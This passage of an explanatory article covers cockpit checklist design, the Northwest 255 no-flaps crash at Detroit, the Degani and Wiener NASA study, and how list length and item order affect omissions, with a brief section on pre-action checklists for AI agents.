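# Aviation checklist design, accidents from skipped items, and pre-action checklists for AI agents

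## What a cockpit checklist is and why it came to be studied

A cockpit checklist is a short written list of aircraft settings that airline pilots confirm aloud on every flight before phases such as engine start, takeoff and landing. Its main purpose is to catch omissions while the crew can still correct them, because a wrong setting that is harmless at the gate can destroy the aircraft a few minutes later. Takeoff, approach and landing take up 27 per cent of an average flight but account for 76.3 per cent of the accidents that write off an airliner. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), the NASA study on which much later work on checklist design is based, cites these figures from an earlier accident analysis.

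Checklists are nearly as old as organised flying. A US Air Service list from 1920 included the advice not to trust any altitude instrument. Cadets who trained on twin-engine aircraft in the Second World War learned the word GUMP, for gas, undercarriage, mixture and props, as Pope (1991) recalls in *Checklists*. Degani and Wiener found the card for a 1943 bomber very similar in concept and design to that of a modern airliner. By then US law had long made such lists compulsory. Federal Aviation Regulation 121.315 required an airline to provide an approved cockpit check procedure for each type of aircraft, designed so that no pilot would need to rely on memory. The regulation did not specify length, order, wording or layout, and inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved or rejected each airline's list without written design criteria.

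### Flaps and slats

Flaps are movable panels along the rear edge of a wing, and slats are similar panels along the front edge. Pilots extend them for takeoff and landing and retract them for cruise, when they would only add drag. When extended, they let the wing produce more lift at a given speed. This lowers the stall speed, below which the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up. A loaded jet needs them to take off at a speed it can reach within the length of the runway.

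The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) on Northwest Airlines Flight 255 shows how much flaps and slats lower an aircraft's stall speed. The flight crashed at Detroit in August 1987 after its crew took off with both retracted. The aircraft, a twin-engine McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, weighed about 144,000 pounds that evening. At that weight, it stalls at 170 knots with a clean wing, meaning one with nothing extended. Slats in their intermediate takeoff position lower the stall speed by 40 knots, and flaps at 11 degrees lower it by another 6 to 8, to 122 to 124 knots. The takeoff card for that weight listed 144 knots as the speed for rotation, when the pilot raises the nose. That is about 20 knots above the stall speed of a correctly set wing and 26 knots below that of a clean one.

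The slats matter far more than the flaps on this type. The board calculated that a DC-9-82 with its slats extended and its flaps retracted would have climbed almost exactly as well as one with both set properly. If both are retracted, the aircraft does not lift off at the usual point but continues along the runway with its nose high. If it does lift off, it flies so close to the stall that the pilot has trouble keeping the wings level. The rolling and the pilot's corrections reduce the lift available for climbing.

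During taxi the wheels carry the weight, so an aircraft with its flaps and slats retracted handles like one that is ready to fly. The takeoff run feels normal too. The flight recorder from Detroit showed acceleration at the predicted rate up to and through rotation speed. The only signs are a few small indications in the cockpit. In the DC-9-82, a single handle on the central pedestal moves both flaps and slats, a dial on the lower right of the centre panel shows the flap angle, and a blue light beside the dial comes on when the slats are in the takeoff position. If the slats are retracted, the light stays dark, which is easy to miss. The NTSB noted that all these cues lie outside or on the edge of the area that pilots watch during takeoff.

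### How a crew prepares for takeoff

Most airliners now have two pilots, a captain, who commands, and a first officer. They usually alternate flying legs, and in the air the pilot who is not flying reads the checklists. Older jets also carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots at his own panel and read out much of the list. Because he was less busy with taxiing and the radio than the pilots, he could act as a kind of inspector. When manufacturers removed the engineer's seat, automation took over some of his duties and the pilots took over the rest. Some airlines then allowed one pilot to both read and answer items in certain phases of flight, so nobody checked the answers.

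Pilots first set the controls from memory, following a learned sequence of hand and eye movements across the panels that they call a flow. Then they read a checklist to verify the settings. The full list for a flight has several task-checklists, each tied to a phase. A Northwest DC-9-82 crew normally had four between the gate and the runway: before start, after start, taxi and before takeoff. These were on a folded card that the pilots clipped to the control column.

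Northwest laid down in its pilots' handbook who was to do what. On the ground the captain had to call for each task-checklist by name, and if he was unusually slow to do so, the first officer had to ask him about it. Asterisks on the card divided the items:

- Where an item had no asterisk, the captain carried it out and gave the answer.
- One asterisk gave the item to the first officer, who both read it out and answered it.
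- Two asterisks meant that both pilots checked the item and both answered.

The flaps item had two asterisks, which meant that the first officer could extend the flaps without telling the captain once the aircraft was clear of the parking ramp. During the taxi checklist, the first officer would read out "flaps", check that the handle, the dial and the slat light agreed, and announce the angle. The captain would look at the dial himself and repeat the angle he saw. After the last item, the first officer was to announce that the taxi checklist was complete, so that both pilots knew it was finished and could turn to other work.

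If all of this fails, the takeoff warning system (TOWS) is there to sound an alarm when the pilots apply takeoff power and the aircraft is not configured for takeoff. In the DC-9-82, a horn sounds first, then a recorded voice names the control at fault, according to *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, a series from AOPA, the US pilots' association.

Jogging the memory is only one use of a checklist. Degani and Wiener counted eight. A checklist gives a tired or hurried crew a fixed standard to fall back on, guides their eyes and hands around the panels in a convenient order, and divides the work between them. Because pilots read it aloud, they can check each other and both keep track of the state of the aircraft. Managers and regulators also use it to control how pilots work. Degani and Wiener added that a checklist should fit daily operations closely enough that pilots do not come to see it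 as a nuisance, an aim designers often overlook.

### Normal and abnormal checklists

The checklist described so far is the normal checklist, which a crew uses on every flight. Airlines also supply abnormal checklists for failures and emergencies, usually in a separate handbook. Both kinds guide pilots' memory, standardize their actions, and help the crew coordinate. But crews use an abnormal checklist only when something has gone wrong, and pilots know that a mistake in following it can turn a routine fault into an accident.

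The normal list has no such urgency. A short-haul pilot may run through it three to ten times a day, and the settings are nearly always right already, so the list seems to accomplish nothing. Degani and Wiener compared this to wearing a seat belt, because drivers know what can happen without one but their own experience gives them little reason to expect it. This was one reason Degani and Wiener concentrated on the normal list, and their findings about habit and boredom do not carry over directly to emergency procedures.

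### How the research began

After a Pan American Boeing 707 took off without flaps and crashed, the NTSB recommended in 1969 that airlines review their checklists to make sure each one reminded the crew, immediately before takeoff, of every item critical for safe flight. The recommendation covered what a checklist should contain and when pilots should read it, but it seems nobody went on to study what kind of checklist pilots would actually follow.

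At the board's public hearing after Northwest 255, Earl Wiener, a University of Miami professor who studied cockpit automation, testified that he knew of no human-factors research, meaning research on how people work with equipment, into how a checklist should be designed. The handbooks he had consulted offered little more than advice that the type should be visible and the list easy to handle. A NASA psychologist at the hearing knew of no such research either. He reported that in flight-simulator sessions, crews who read and answered their checklists as prescribed tended to make fewer errors, but the project was unfinished and its team had released no conclusions. Those crews may also have made fewer errors because they were more careful in general.

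The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), sent to the FAA on 27 June, observed that Northwest's card did not differ substantially from those of other airlines, and that nothing on it would alert a pilot to a task-checklist left undone. It asked the FAA to convene a research group from NASA, industry and pilots' organisations to find out whether any type or method of presenting a checklist "produces better performance on the part of user personnel". A companion recommendation called for typography standards. According to Degani and Wiener, the FAA first responded with bulletins to airlines and inspectors. In one, the agency asked smaller carriers for checklists in "clear, concise, and legible form" without explaining what that meant.

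Northwest 255 was one of three takeoff accidents the board investigated within 15 months in which it named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause. In another, a commuter crew in New Orleans failed to apply maximum takeoff power. In the third, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 tried to take off from Dallas-Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted, as the Northwest aircraft had done at Detroit. A similar accident happened at sea in March 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge with her bow doors open and capsized just outside the harbour.

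### The 1990 NASA study

Wiener and Asaf Degani, of the San Jose State University Foundation, studied checklists under a contract with NASA's Ames Research Center. They first examined the paper card as a visual display, which was roughly what the board had asked about, but came to regard the card as "only the outer shell of the problem". They thought the core of the problem lay in the ideas behind the design of the lists and in the social pressures that led some pilots to misuse or ignore them.

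Degani and Wiener drew on three kinds of evidence. First, they watched 42 crews at one US airline that flew Boeing 737s and 757s, sitting in the spare cockpit seat for 72 flights and about 140 hours. The crews did not know what the observers were looking for. Degani and Wiener also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven major US airlines, in meetings arranged by the pilots' union, and promised to destroy their notes afterwards. Finally, they searched three collections of reports: the NTSB's, a worldwide file of 12,000 accident reports kept by the International Civil Aviation Organization, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots and controllers send voluntary accounts of things that went wrong.

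Degani and Wiener considered counting cases in a file of 12,000 accidents but decided against it, because most of the reports gave the outcome of an accident without identifying the checklist error behind it. ASRS reports are also voluntary, so the number received on any subject depends on people's willingness to report as well as on how often the thing happens. Degani and Wiener quoted the ASRS accounts only as illustrations. *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal version of the work, states that the study "was not intended to provide statistical estimates".

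A design like this is good for showing that something happens and how. Degani saw six crews fly the 757, and two of them skipped the in-flight checklists on one leg with an observer sitting behind them. Six crews are too few to estimate a rate for the industry, but the case shows that working airline crews sometimes skip a checklist entirely. Being watched tends to make pilots more careful, so they may well skip checklists more often when no observer is there. Pilots' own reports add what an observer cannot see, such as what a pilot expected a gauge to show when he glanced at it and misread it.

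The study is much weaker on how often these things happen and on what would prevent them. All the flights belonged to a single airline, and Degani and Wiener themselves argued that an airline's culture shapes how its pilots treat checklists. The observers took no notes in the cockpit and kept no record of names, flight numbers or dates. This protected the crews, but it also means that the observations rest on memory after the flight and cannot be checked. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare crews given different kinds of checklist, so the board's question to the FAA, whether some way of presenting a checklist works better than the rest, remained open. The design guidelines at the end of the 1990 report are reasoned advice from two people who had watched many checklists go well and badly, rather than the results of a trial.

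### Agents and pre-action checklists

AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that acts by calling tools to run a command, edit a file or send a message, for example. The model acts through ordinary software called the scaffold, which holds its instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Some of these actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a program, are as hard to undo as a takeoff. A pre-action checklist is a set of conditions to confirm before such an action takes effect, for example that a backup exists and that the command points at the test system and not the live one.

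## Northwest 255: a taxi checklist that was never started

A paper checklist gives no signal when it is due, so someone has to remember it, choose the moment and ask for it. On the ground at Northwest, that was the captain's job. He also had to recall whether the crew had finished the earlier lists. Degani and Wiener found that many pilots relied on cues in their surroundings. Closing the cabin doors reminded them of the before-start list, the taxi clearance reminded them of the taxi list, and the painted hold line short of the runway reminded them of the before-takeoff list. Relying on these cues was mostly a personal habit that airlines had not written into their procedures. A cue may be missing on a given day, or pilots may miss it while they are busy with something else.

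Some cues are also much weaker than others. The NTSB pointed out that the last engine start leads naturally to the after-start list, and that a crew must reach the hold line before entering the runway. The taxi list has no such cue, because a crew can reasonably read it at any time between starting to taxi and reaching the runway. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished it within a minute or two of starting to taxi. During that time they were also talking to ground control and finding their place in the traffic.

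The layout of the checklist card did not help. After the after-start list, a pilot had to turn the card over and clip it back on the control column to see the taxi list. The before-takeoff list was on the same side, so the card would look the same if a crew skipped the taxi list and went straight to the before-takeoff list.

### Detroit, 16 August 1987

Flight 255 was bound for Santa Ana, California, by way of Phoenix. It left the gate 33 minutes late, according to *Northwest 255 at DTW* (Lauber, 1989), by John Lauber, a psychologist and one of the four NTSB members who signed the accident report. Santa Ana had a night curfew, and at the gate the pilots already doubted that they would get there.

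At 20:28, a few minutes before the aircraft left the gate, the control tower finished reversing the direction of traffic because the wind was shifting. The runways were numbered 21 in the old direction and 3 in the new one. The crew's paperwork gave takeoff figures only for runways 21 left and 21 right.

The first officer began the before-start list at 20:29:10 by reading out "brakes". Eight seconds later the captain said, "Lets do the checklist." The captain did not call for another list before the crash. At 20:34:08, with the engines running, the first officer began the after-start list unprompted, got one answer from the captain and answered the remaining items himself. He did not announce that the list was complete.

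At 20:34:50 a ground controller cleared the flight to taxi and told the crew to expect runway 3 centre. The controller also asked whether they had information H, the latest recorded broadcast of weather and runways in use. The first officer said they had, although he had not yet listened to it. At 20:35:43 the controller told them to leave the ramp at taxiway Charlie and change to another radio frequency. The first officer repeated the route but not the frequency, and did not retune the radio. Twelve seconds later he told the captain that he was leaving the radio to get the new broadcast.

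The first officer would normally have moved the flap handle at about this time. The captain, who was steering, asked for a head count and then talked with a flight attendant about who would sit in the spare seats. At 20:36:37 a voice that investigators could not identify said that the takeoff speeds were okay, and three seconds later the captain said "trim setting". Nobody replied to either remark. The first three items on the taxi checklist are flaps, trim and speeds, in that order.

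At 20:37:08 the captain asked whether they could use runway 3 centre, the shortest of the three available. The first officer said he would check, and began looking through the manual of weight limits. While he looked, they lost track of taxiway Charlie and went past it. The first officer reported this at 20:38:01 and received a new route. He then spent some time discussing with a second controller why he had not changed frequency. At about 20:39:30 the pilots finally determined that the aircraft was light enough for the runway. The limit at 88°F was 146,060 pounds, about 2,000 more than the aircraft weighed.

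The crew had been taxiing for nearly five minutes and had passed both the ramp and the stretch of taxiway where they would ordinarily have read the taxi checklist. Degani and Wiener, following the board, concluded that the usual cues for the checklist were gone by the time the distractions ended. In the quiet minutes that followed, the pilots chatted about the make of a commuter aircraft they could see, and at 20:42:08 the first officer told the tower they were ready.

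The tower sent the crew onto the runway to wait. At 20:43:04 the first officer went through the last items on the before-takeoff list, which were the transponder, the warning-light panel and the ignition. The list had no flaps item. The aircraft then stood with its brakes on for nearly a minute, until the tower cleared it for takeoff at 20:44:04.

As the engines came up to power, the pilots could not engage the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically. The captain found that they had not set the thrust computer, a step on the taxi list, and corrected this before the aircraft reached 100 knots. To a reader of the transcript, this looks like a clear hint that they had skipped the whole list, but Lauber argued that people are slow to give up a belief they already hold, and that until then nothing had suggested to the crew that anything was wrong.

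The first officer called for rotation at 20:44:57. The aircraft left the ground late, rolled from side to side and, at 20:45:19, hit a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the end of the runway. The crash killed two people on the ground and 154 of the 155 people on board, all except a four-year-old girl.

### What the board established and what it surmised

The flight data recorder showed the flaps and slats retracted whenever it was running, from pushback to impact, and investigators found the flap handle in the wreckage still in the retracted position. Two Northwest first officers who watched the takeoff remembered seeing the flaps extended, but they had watched in twilight, and the physical evidence contradicts them. The voice recording shows that the captain did not call for the taxi checklist, the first officer did not ask him about it, and neither man announced a flap setting.

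The board determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure that the flaps and slats were extended. It also found that a loss of electrical power to the takeoff warning system contributed to the accident because it kept the warning from sounding.

The board could not conclusively determine why the first officer left the flap handle alone. It suggested that he might have deliberately delayed setting the flaps because a different runway might need a different setting. This is plausible, since the controller had mentioned runway 3 centre before the aircraft began to taxi. But neither pilot links the flaps to the runway change in the transcript, and the first sign of doubt about the runway came from the captain, more than two minutes after the taxi clearance. The crew had already chosen 11 degrees, and the check confirmed that this setting would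 work. If the first officer was waiting for that result, something else must have kept him from setting the flaps afterwards.

The board suggested that habit was the cause. First officers on the type extended the flaps at the same point on every flight, so by the time he looked up from the weight charts, he may have assumed he had already done it. The captain had even less to go on, because the procedure did not require anyone to tell him the flaps were extended. The board also believed that both men thought they had completed the list. Their behaviour fits that explanation, but it would also fit if neither of them had thought about the list at all, and a voice recording cannot show which is true.

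### Poor discipline or weak design

The board put most weight on the crew's discipline. It noted that they had gone past their gate on arrival and had to turn round, had apparently left the weather radar on after landing, and had missed a turn during the taxi at an airport the captain knew well. Based on these lapses and the way the crew handled the checklists, the board judged their performance to be below the standard of an airline crew.

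It particularly criticized how the two men had divided the work. At the gate the first officer signed the flight release, which regulations reserve to the captain, and the captain did not object in front of the company agent. After that the first officer started the lists himself, while the captain began three conversations unrelated to the flight. This reversed the roles in Northwest's handbook. Once the first officer had taken over calling for the lists, nobody was backing him up, and he was also handling the radio, the weather and the weight limits.

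Their training had given little opportunity to notice this. In his most recent simulator session, each pilot had flown with an instructor in the other seat, so the instructor was part of the crew he was supposed to be observing. Their last teamwork training was in 1983 and lasted three and a half hours.

Colleagues, however, described the captain as strict and said he always used the checklist. The board reasoned that two well-regarded pilots would not have been so comfortable working this loosely unless they had often seen other crews do the same, though it admitted that it could not confirm this. A simpler possibility is that the two developed their own habits over the 18 legs they had flown together on six days earlier that month.

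Lauber gave more weight to the design of the procedure. He described skilled work as a chain of "scripts", each prompted by the event before it. At the gate, permission to push back led to the before-start list, which led to starting the engines, which led to the after-start list and the request to taxi. But no specific event prompted the crew to move the flap handle or read the taxi list. Lauber argued that if something disturbs the chain at such a point, a crew can miss a whole script and never find out unless a later check catches it.

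The four lists at Detroit offer a rough test of the two readings.

| Task-checklist | Usual cue, according to the NTSB | Did the captain call for it? | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before start | Final closing of the cabin door | Yes, after the first officer had begun | Read it and announced it complete |
| After start | Last engine started | No | Read it, with no announcement |
| Taxi | None in particular | No | Never read it |
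| Before takeoff | Hold line or turn in the takeoff queue | No | Covered its items, with no announcement |

The crew was careless with all four checklists but missed only the taxi checklist, the one without a definite cue. Poor discipline alone should have made the after-start and before-takeoff checklists just as likely to be missed. But this is one flight, and the worst distractions also came during the taxi, so the table can't show whether the weak cue or the distractions caused the omission.

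Lauber proposed tying each list to a distinct event, such as the start of taxi or leaving the ramp, and stating clearly who must begin it. At Detroit, either event would have come at a bad time. The first officer turned to the weather broadcast almost as soon as the aircraft moved, and the ramp exit was the taxiway the crew failed to find. With a fixed cue, both pilots would have expected the list at the same moment, but they would still have had to notice the cue. The hold line is a better cue because a crew must stop there or get a clearance to continue.

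Lauber also called the crew's lack of teamwork the most fundamental human-performance problem in the accident, because it allowed the first omission to go undiscovered. His remarks added no new evidence to the investigation he had helped to conclude, and Degani and Wiener's account of the taxi also relied on the board's report. Still, the design explanation better accounts for which checklist the crew missed, while the discipline explanation better accounts for why neither pilot caught the omission.

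### The merger with Republic

Both pilots came from Republic Airlines, which Northwest had finished buying on 12 August 1986, a year before the accident. The FAA had allowed the two companies to keep their own operating rules for 18 months, so the pilots were not adapting to a new employer's procedures. The FAA's accident summary, *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC*, confirms that the flight crews stayed separate and followed their former company's procedures. Northwest had not flown DC-9s before the purchase, so nearly all the training staff also came from Republic. The merger had changed the crews' checklists only in how they covered communication with the cabin.

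The airline did make one important change after the purchase, removing flaps from the before-takeoff list in December 1986 with the FAA's approval. But the change had begun at Republic in May 1985, well before the merger. Crews had previously taxied with the flaps at 15 degrees to shield the engines from debris, then reset them near the runway. When the manufacturer decided that the shielding mattered less than it had thought, Republic told crews to select the takeoff setting at the start of taxi and moved the check to the taxi list. For a transitional period the item was on both lists. If it had still been on both in August 1987, the list that the first officer went through on the runway would have included flaps.

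The merger may have affected the pilots personally. The captain had qualified to command the larger Boeing 757 in February 1986, but Northwest disposed of Republic's 757s, and he had to requalify on the DC-9-82 in May 1987. Lauber believed that this setback, the clash of company cultures and the pressure of the schedule had affected the crew's performance, but he conceded that probably nobody could prove it. The board looked into the pilots' personal backgrounds and their activities in the days before the flight and found nothing remarkable.

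Mergers can disrupt how crews start a checklist. Degani and Wiener quoted a captain whose old airline had first officers extend the flaps when the ramp agent saluted the aircraft away, which gave them a clear cue. The airline that bought it allowed this only away from the ramp and on the captain's command, and prohibited crews from completing the taxi list while taxiing on one engine. The captain shut down an engine to save fuel in a long queue, and later called for the before-takeoff list while rolling onto the runway with another aircraft coming in to land. The takeoff warning alerted him that the flaps and slats were not set.

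Degani and Wiener noted that an airline that buys another tends to assume its own methods are right and that it has little to learn from the airline it bought. From their interviews, they also came to believe that some pilots unconsciously took out their anger at a merger on the normal checklist, because it was routine, seemed safe to neglect and had no visible enforcement. They interviewed only 15 pilots, which is a small sample for that conclusion. They advised managers to expect such trouble, stay alert to it and treat the acquired crews with sensitivity. The captain who had lost his salute cue made a more specific request, that the authorities consider an airline's past practices before they approve new checklists for its crews.

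## Which items go on the list, how many, and in what order

Northwest had decided that one flaps check, on the taxi list, was enough. An airline has to decide how many times to check each control its pilots set, and on which lists. Federal law did not name the items a list must include, so airlines flying identical aircraft could make very different choices.

Degani and Wiener compared the checklists that two airlines used on the Boeing 757 between engine start and takeoff. One had 50 items and the other had 13. The counts exclude items unique to one airline, so most of the gap comes from the airlines' different opinions about what a checklist should do.

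### The dispute over length

Some designers think a checklist should cover every setting involved in configuring the aircraft, because its purpose is to verify that the crew has configured the aircraft correctly, and a setting left off the list is not checked again. Others would include only the settings that would directly cause harm if missed, because pilots have already set the controls from memory and some will rush through a long list or ignore it.

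Even people who want a short list disagree about its contents. Some argue that the shoulder harness is critical enough to include. Others reply that fastening it is second nature to a pilot and that forgetting it is very unlikely to cause an accident. Nobody disputes the items, such as flaps before takeoff, whose omission can by itself cause a crash. Pilots call these killer items.

Boeing's 1985 manual for the 757 limited normal checklists to steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and left out anything the aircraft's alerting computers would display. The Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, recommended nearly the same rule in 1986. Some airlines that flew the 757 disagreed and had crews check items the computers also monitored. Supporters of Boeing's rule said that a computer monitors switches more reliably than a person does and that a shorter list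 means less work and distraction. Opponents said that computers fail, and pointed to the takeoff warnings that did not sound on Northwest 255 and Delta 1141.

Managers have reason to prefer a long list because they cannot watch their crews, and a list that covers everything gives them some assurance that the crews have done everything. Legal departments want to include doubtful items because a lawyer can easily point to a missing item after an accident, but proving that forty unnecessary items made a crew hurry is much harder. Degani and Wiener noted that the success of a short list is difficult to measure in daily service and even harder to defend after a crash. They expected that airlines would never agree on which items were important enough to include.

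The right length also depends on the kind of flying. One airline's list for the DC-9-50, a short- and medium-range jet, had 81 items for engine start, taxi and takeoff. On some older aircraft, the list before engine start alone had 76 items on the day's first flight and 37 at intermediate stops. Short-haul pilots may read their checklists 10 to 30 times a trip, and pilots at the airline with the 81-item list told Degani and Wiener that they worried about poor checklist discipline. Long-haul pilots read theirs four to eight times a trip and objected less to a long list. They have few places to divert to over an ocean, so the list may be their last chance to catch something they forgot.

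Whether an item belongs on the list depends on its importance and on whether the crew would notice its omission in time without the list. The reliability analysts Swain and Guttman pointed out in a 1980 draft handbook on human error in power plants, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that some omissions correct themselves. If a worker cannot do step 5 until step 4 is done, he will discover a missed step 4 when he tries step 5. A pilot who forgets to extend the flaps before takeoff gets no such signal during taxi.

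On the approach to land, pilots extend the flaps in stages as they slow down and descend, and they can feel and see the effect on speed, pitch and rate of descent. Degani and Wiener searched the ASRS reports from airlines and military transports for 1983 to 1989 and found no crew that had landed without extending the flaps. They did find many crews that had missed some other duty while reading the landing checklist just before touchdown. Flapless landings may have happened without being reported, but the search suggests that an item can need a check far more in one phase of flight than in another.

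### How lists grow and what crews do with them

Airlines usually revise their checklists after first designing them. On one airline's 757s, the no-smoking sign came on automatically when the pilots lowered the landing gear, which was the flight attendants' signal to prepare the cabin for landing. According to reports sent to the FAA, these aircraft landed twice with flight attendants standing in the aisle. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline then required pilots to switch the sign on by hand and added this to the before-landing list. The automatic sign was meant to reduce the crew's work during a busy part of the flight, but the change gave them another task.

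According to Degani and Wiener, a manager who learns that one pilot has made an error often concludes that others could make it too, and that only a new checklist item will stop them. Sometimes the new item also shows regulators that the airline has dealt with the problem. Each addition may be reasonable on its own, but pilots take the whole list less seriously as minor items accumulate. The first guideline in the 1990 report advises airlines not to use the checklist to resolve discipline problems.

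Airlines also change their checklists because of new equipment, new regulations and the wish to standardize across aircraft types. Some of these changes add items that matter on one type but are pointless on another. Frequent revision can cause problems even when the list stays the same length. After the Air New Orleans crash in 1987, the NTSB found that the airline's normal checklist had changed seven times between January and May that year, and suggested that this may have confused the crews.

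Operators can also shorten their lists. One short-haul airline cut items from the checklist for its older 737s by applying the 757's minimal approach, but Degani and Wiener gave no figures on whether its crews made fewer errors afterwards. In corporate flying, where the same pilots fly together regularly, Pope said crews tended to run the complete list on the first flight of the day and a "shortened checklist" on later legs. This saves time but assumes that nothing has changed at the stops in between. In one ASRS report, mechanics worked on a three-engine jet during a stop and left its engine start levers in idle instead of cut-off. The crew's full list included a check of the levers, but the list for intermediate stops did not, and the crew did not notice the problem until engine start.

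If a long list does not fit the time available, pilots shorten it in their own ways. Some check only the items they think could be fatal to miss. Others set the controls while reading, so they no longer use the list to check what they have already done. But pilots soon memorize a very short list and stop reading it. Degani saw two 757 crews skip their in-flight lists, both on the last leg of the day, a short flight after a long one. In each crew, the captain should have read the list, and the first officer did not comment. Degani and Wiener thought the small number of items had also made the lists tempting to memorize.

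Crews recite lists from memory for reasons other than shortness. At night, some took the card from its slot but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card and recited the items without removing it. A flight engineer on a Boeing 727, an older three-engine jet, ran every list of a trip from memory while his card sat in a crack at the edge of his panel. Repetition is probably a large part of the explanation, and crews repeat long lists as well as short ones.

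*On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) extended the argument from checklists to cockpit procedures in general. Degani and Wiener noted that pilots had departed from procedure even at airlines known for having a procedure for nearly everything. An earlier analysis of 93 accidents that destroyed jet airliners had found deviation from basic procedures to be the leading crew-related cause, at 33 per cent. They thought this label could mislead, and argued that before blaming the pilot, an investigator should ask whether the procedure suited the conditions in which it was used. That question applies, for example, to an 81-item checklist used on a short turnaround.

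### The chance of missing an item

One argument for a short list is that every extra item is one more that a crew can miss. The 1990 report quotes two figures that allow a rough calculation. They come from the final version of Swain and Guttman's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories), which estimates how often plant staff make particular mistakes. Swain and Guttman put the chance of omitting any one item at 1 in 100 when a list has no provision for checking off finished items, and at 3 in 1,000 when it does. An ordinary paper card in a cockpit has no such provision.

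If *p* is the chance of missing one item, the chance of completing it is 1 − *p*. For a list of *n* items, and assuming that missing one item does not affect the chance of missing another, the chance of completing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of missing at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Applied to the airline lists, the formula gives these results:

| Items | List | No check-off (*p* = 0.01) | With check-off (*p* = 0.003) |
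|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Shorter 757 list, engine start to takeoff | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| 50 | Longer 757 list, engine start to takeoff | 39.5% | 13.9% |
| 81 | DC-9-50 list, engine start to takeoff | 55.7% | 21.6% |

By this estimate, giving a crew a way to mark finished items on a 50-item list would help about as much as cutting the list to 15 items.

The percentages are much less certain than they look. The general guideline in the 1980 draft was that the true value of an error rate between 0.001 and 0.01 could be three times higher or lower, and Swain and Guttman said that such bounds reflected their own judgement. With that range, the chance of missing at least one item on the 50-item list without check-off is anywhere from 15 to 78 per cent. The estimates are also for nuclear plant work, whereas an airline crew reads a familiar list aloud several times a day. Degani and Wiener quoted the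 two rates without saying what length of list each applied to.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Omissions tend to cluster, since a pilot who loses his place may skip several lines, and the crew at Detroit missed an entire task-checklist. If omissions cluster while the average rate stays the same, crews will miss something on fewer flights, but miss more items on those flights. If a crew always either completed the whole list or missed all of it, the chance of an omission would be 1 per cent however long the list was.

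The formula also counts every item equally. It assumes a crew is as likely to miss the flaps on a list of 13 items as on a list of 81, and that the longer list only adds chances to miss something else. It therefore does not show that cutting a list protects the killer items. Cutting protects them only if each item is more likely to be missed on a longer list, or if long lists make crews careless. Swain and Guttman recognized that people may be more likely to overlook any given item as a list grows, and many pilots complained to Degani and Wiener that they had skipped items on long lists. If they are right, using a single rate for all three lists understates the difference between them.

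The table also omits the drawback of a short list. The airline with 13 items left out at least 37 that the other airline's crews checked, so its crews relied entirely on memory or alerting computers for those settings. But most missed items do no harm, because the pilots have usually set the control correctly before they start reading the checklist. The percentages are the chance that a crew misses something on the checklist, which is far higher than the chance that an aircraft takes off in the wrong configuration.

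### The order of the items

A pilot using a paper checklist can keep track of his place only by the order of the items. Degani and Wiener gave several principles for choosing that order, and the first is to follow the sequence in which the aircraft's systems are turned on and used. For example, checking hydraulic pressure is useless before the crew has turned on the hydraulic pumps. This principle constrains the order most around engine start, when the electrical, hydraulic and air-conditioning systems come on one after another. Altimeters, lights and cabin signs depend much less on earlier steps, so a designer can place them almost anywhere.

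When the aircraft's systems don't dictate the order of items, the list can follow the layout of the cockpit. A list in the same order as the pilots' flow is easier to learn and keeps the eyes and hands moving in one direction. Degani and Wiener suggested working from the top of the overhead panel downwards, partly because lowering the arms and head is less tiring than raising them. After an interruption, a pilot may also remember which panel he had reached even if he has forgotten the line on the card. For support they cited a 1975 experiment by H. R. Booher, in which people operated a control panel using instructions with different mixtures of words and pictures. People were most accurate when pictures guided their movements and words confirmed the specific tasks. This fits the idea of combining a flow with a printed list, but Booher tested the form of the instructions, not the order of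 a checklist.

The order also has to match what other people are doing around the aircraft. Ground staff close the cargo doors just before engine start, so the crew could not complete an item about the doors on an earlier list. In one ASRS report, a crew at Denver reached the fuel item during preflight checks before the truck had fuelled the aircraft. They postponed the item, continued with the list and took off. About ten minutes later, the flight engineer noticed that nobody had fuelled the aircraft, and they returned to Denver. The reporter estimated that the fuel was not on board by the end of the preflight list on about 75 per cent of that airline's departures from Denver, so crews there usually had to remember an unfinished item. Because such routines differ between airlines, Degani and Wiener doubted that anyone could write one normal checklist for the whole country.

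Long lists also benefit from being divided into chunks, groups of related items that a person can remember as a unit. The psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, give or take two, and that each item can itself be a group. Degani and Wiener recommended grouping checklist items by system, such as hydraulics or electrics, and visibly separating the groups on the card. Designers can also split a very long list into smaller task-checklists. Degani and Wiener did not want every list split this way, but they called a single task-checklist of 76 items "somewhat absurd".

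The NRC draft contains similar advice on individual steps, in its questions for judging written maintenance procedures. Ideally a step contains one action, but it can contain up to three if they all serve one result, as when someone turns a switch, reads a gauge and records the value. People are less likely to remember a longer string of actions accurately, especially if they are unrelated.

Degani and Wiener argued that the most critical items should come first. A captain tends to call for a checklist when things are quiet, for example when the aircraft is clear of obstacles on the ramp and he knows the taxi route. The crew is therefore most likely to complete the first item, and interruptions become more likely as they work down the list.

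These principles can conflict. For example, if the flap handle is in the middle of the flow, putting flaps first on the list breaks the movement across the panels. In most such cases, Degani and Wiener gave the critical item priority over both cockpit layout and the timing of outside events. They did not say that it should override the operating sequence of the aircraft's systems, which would rarely be practical because a pilot cannot usefully check something that is not yet running.

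This rule did not help the crew of Northwest 255. Flaps were the first item on their taxi list, where Degani and Wiener would have put them, but nobody began the list. The 1990 report also cites no experiment in which crews used checklists of different lengths or item orders.

### Checks close to the runway

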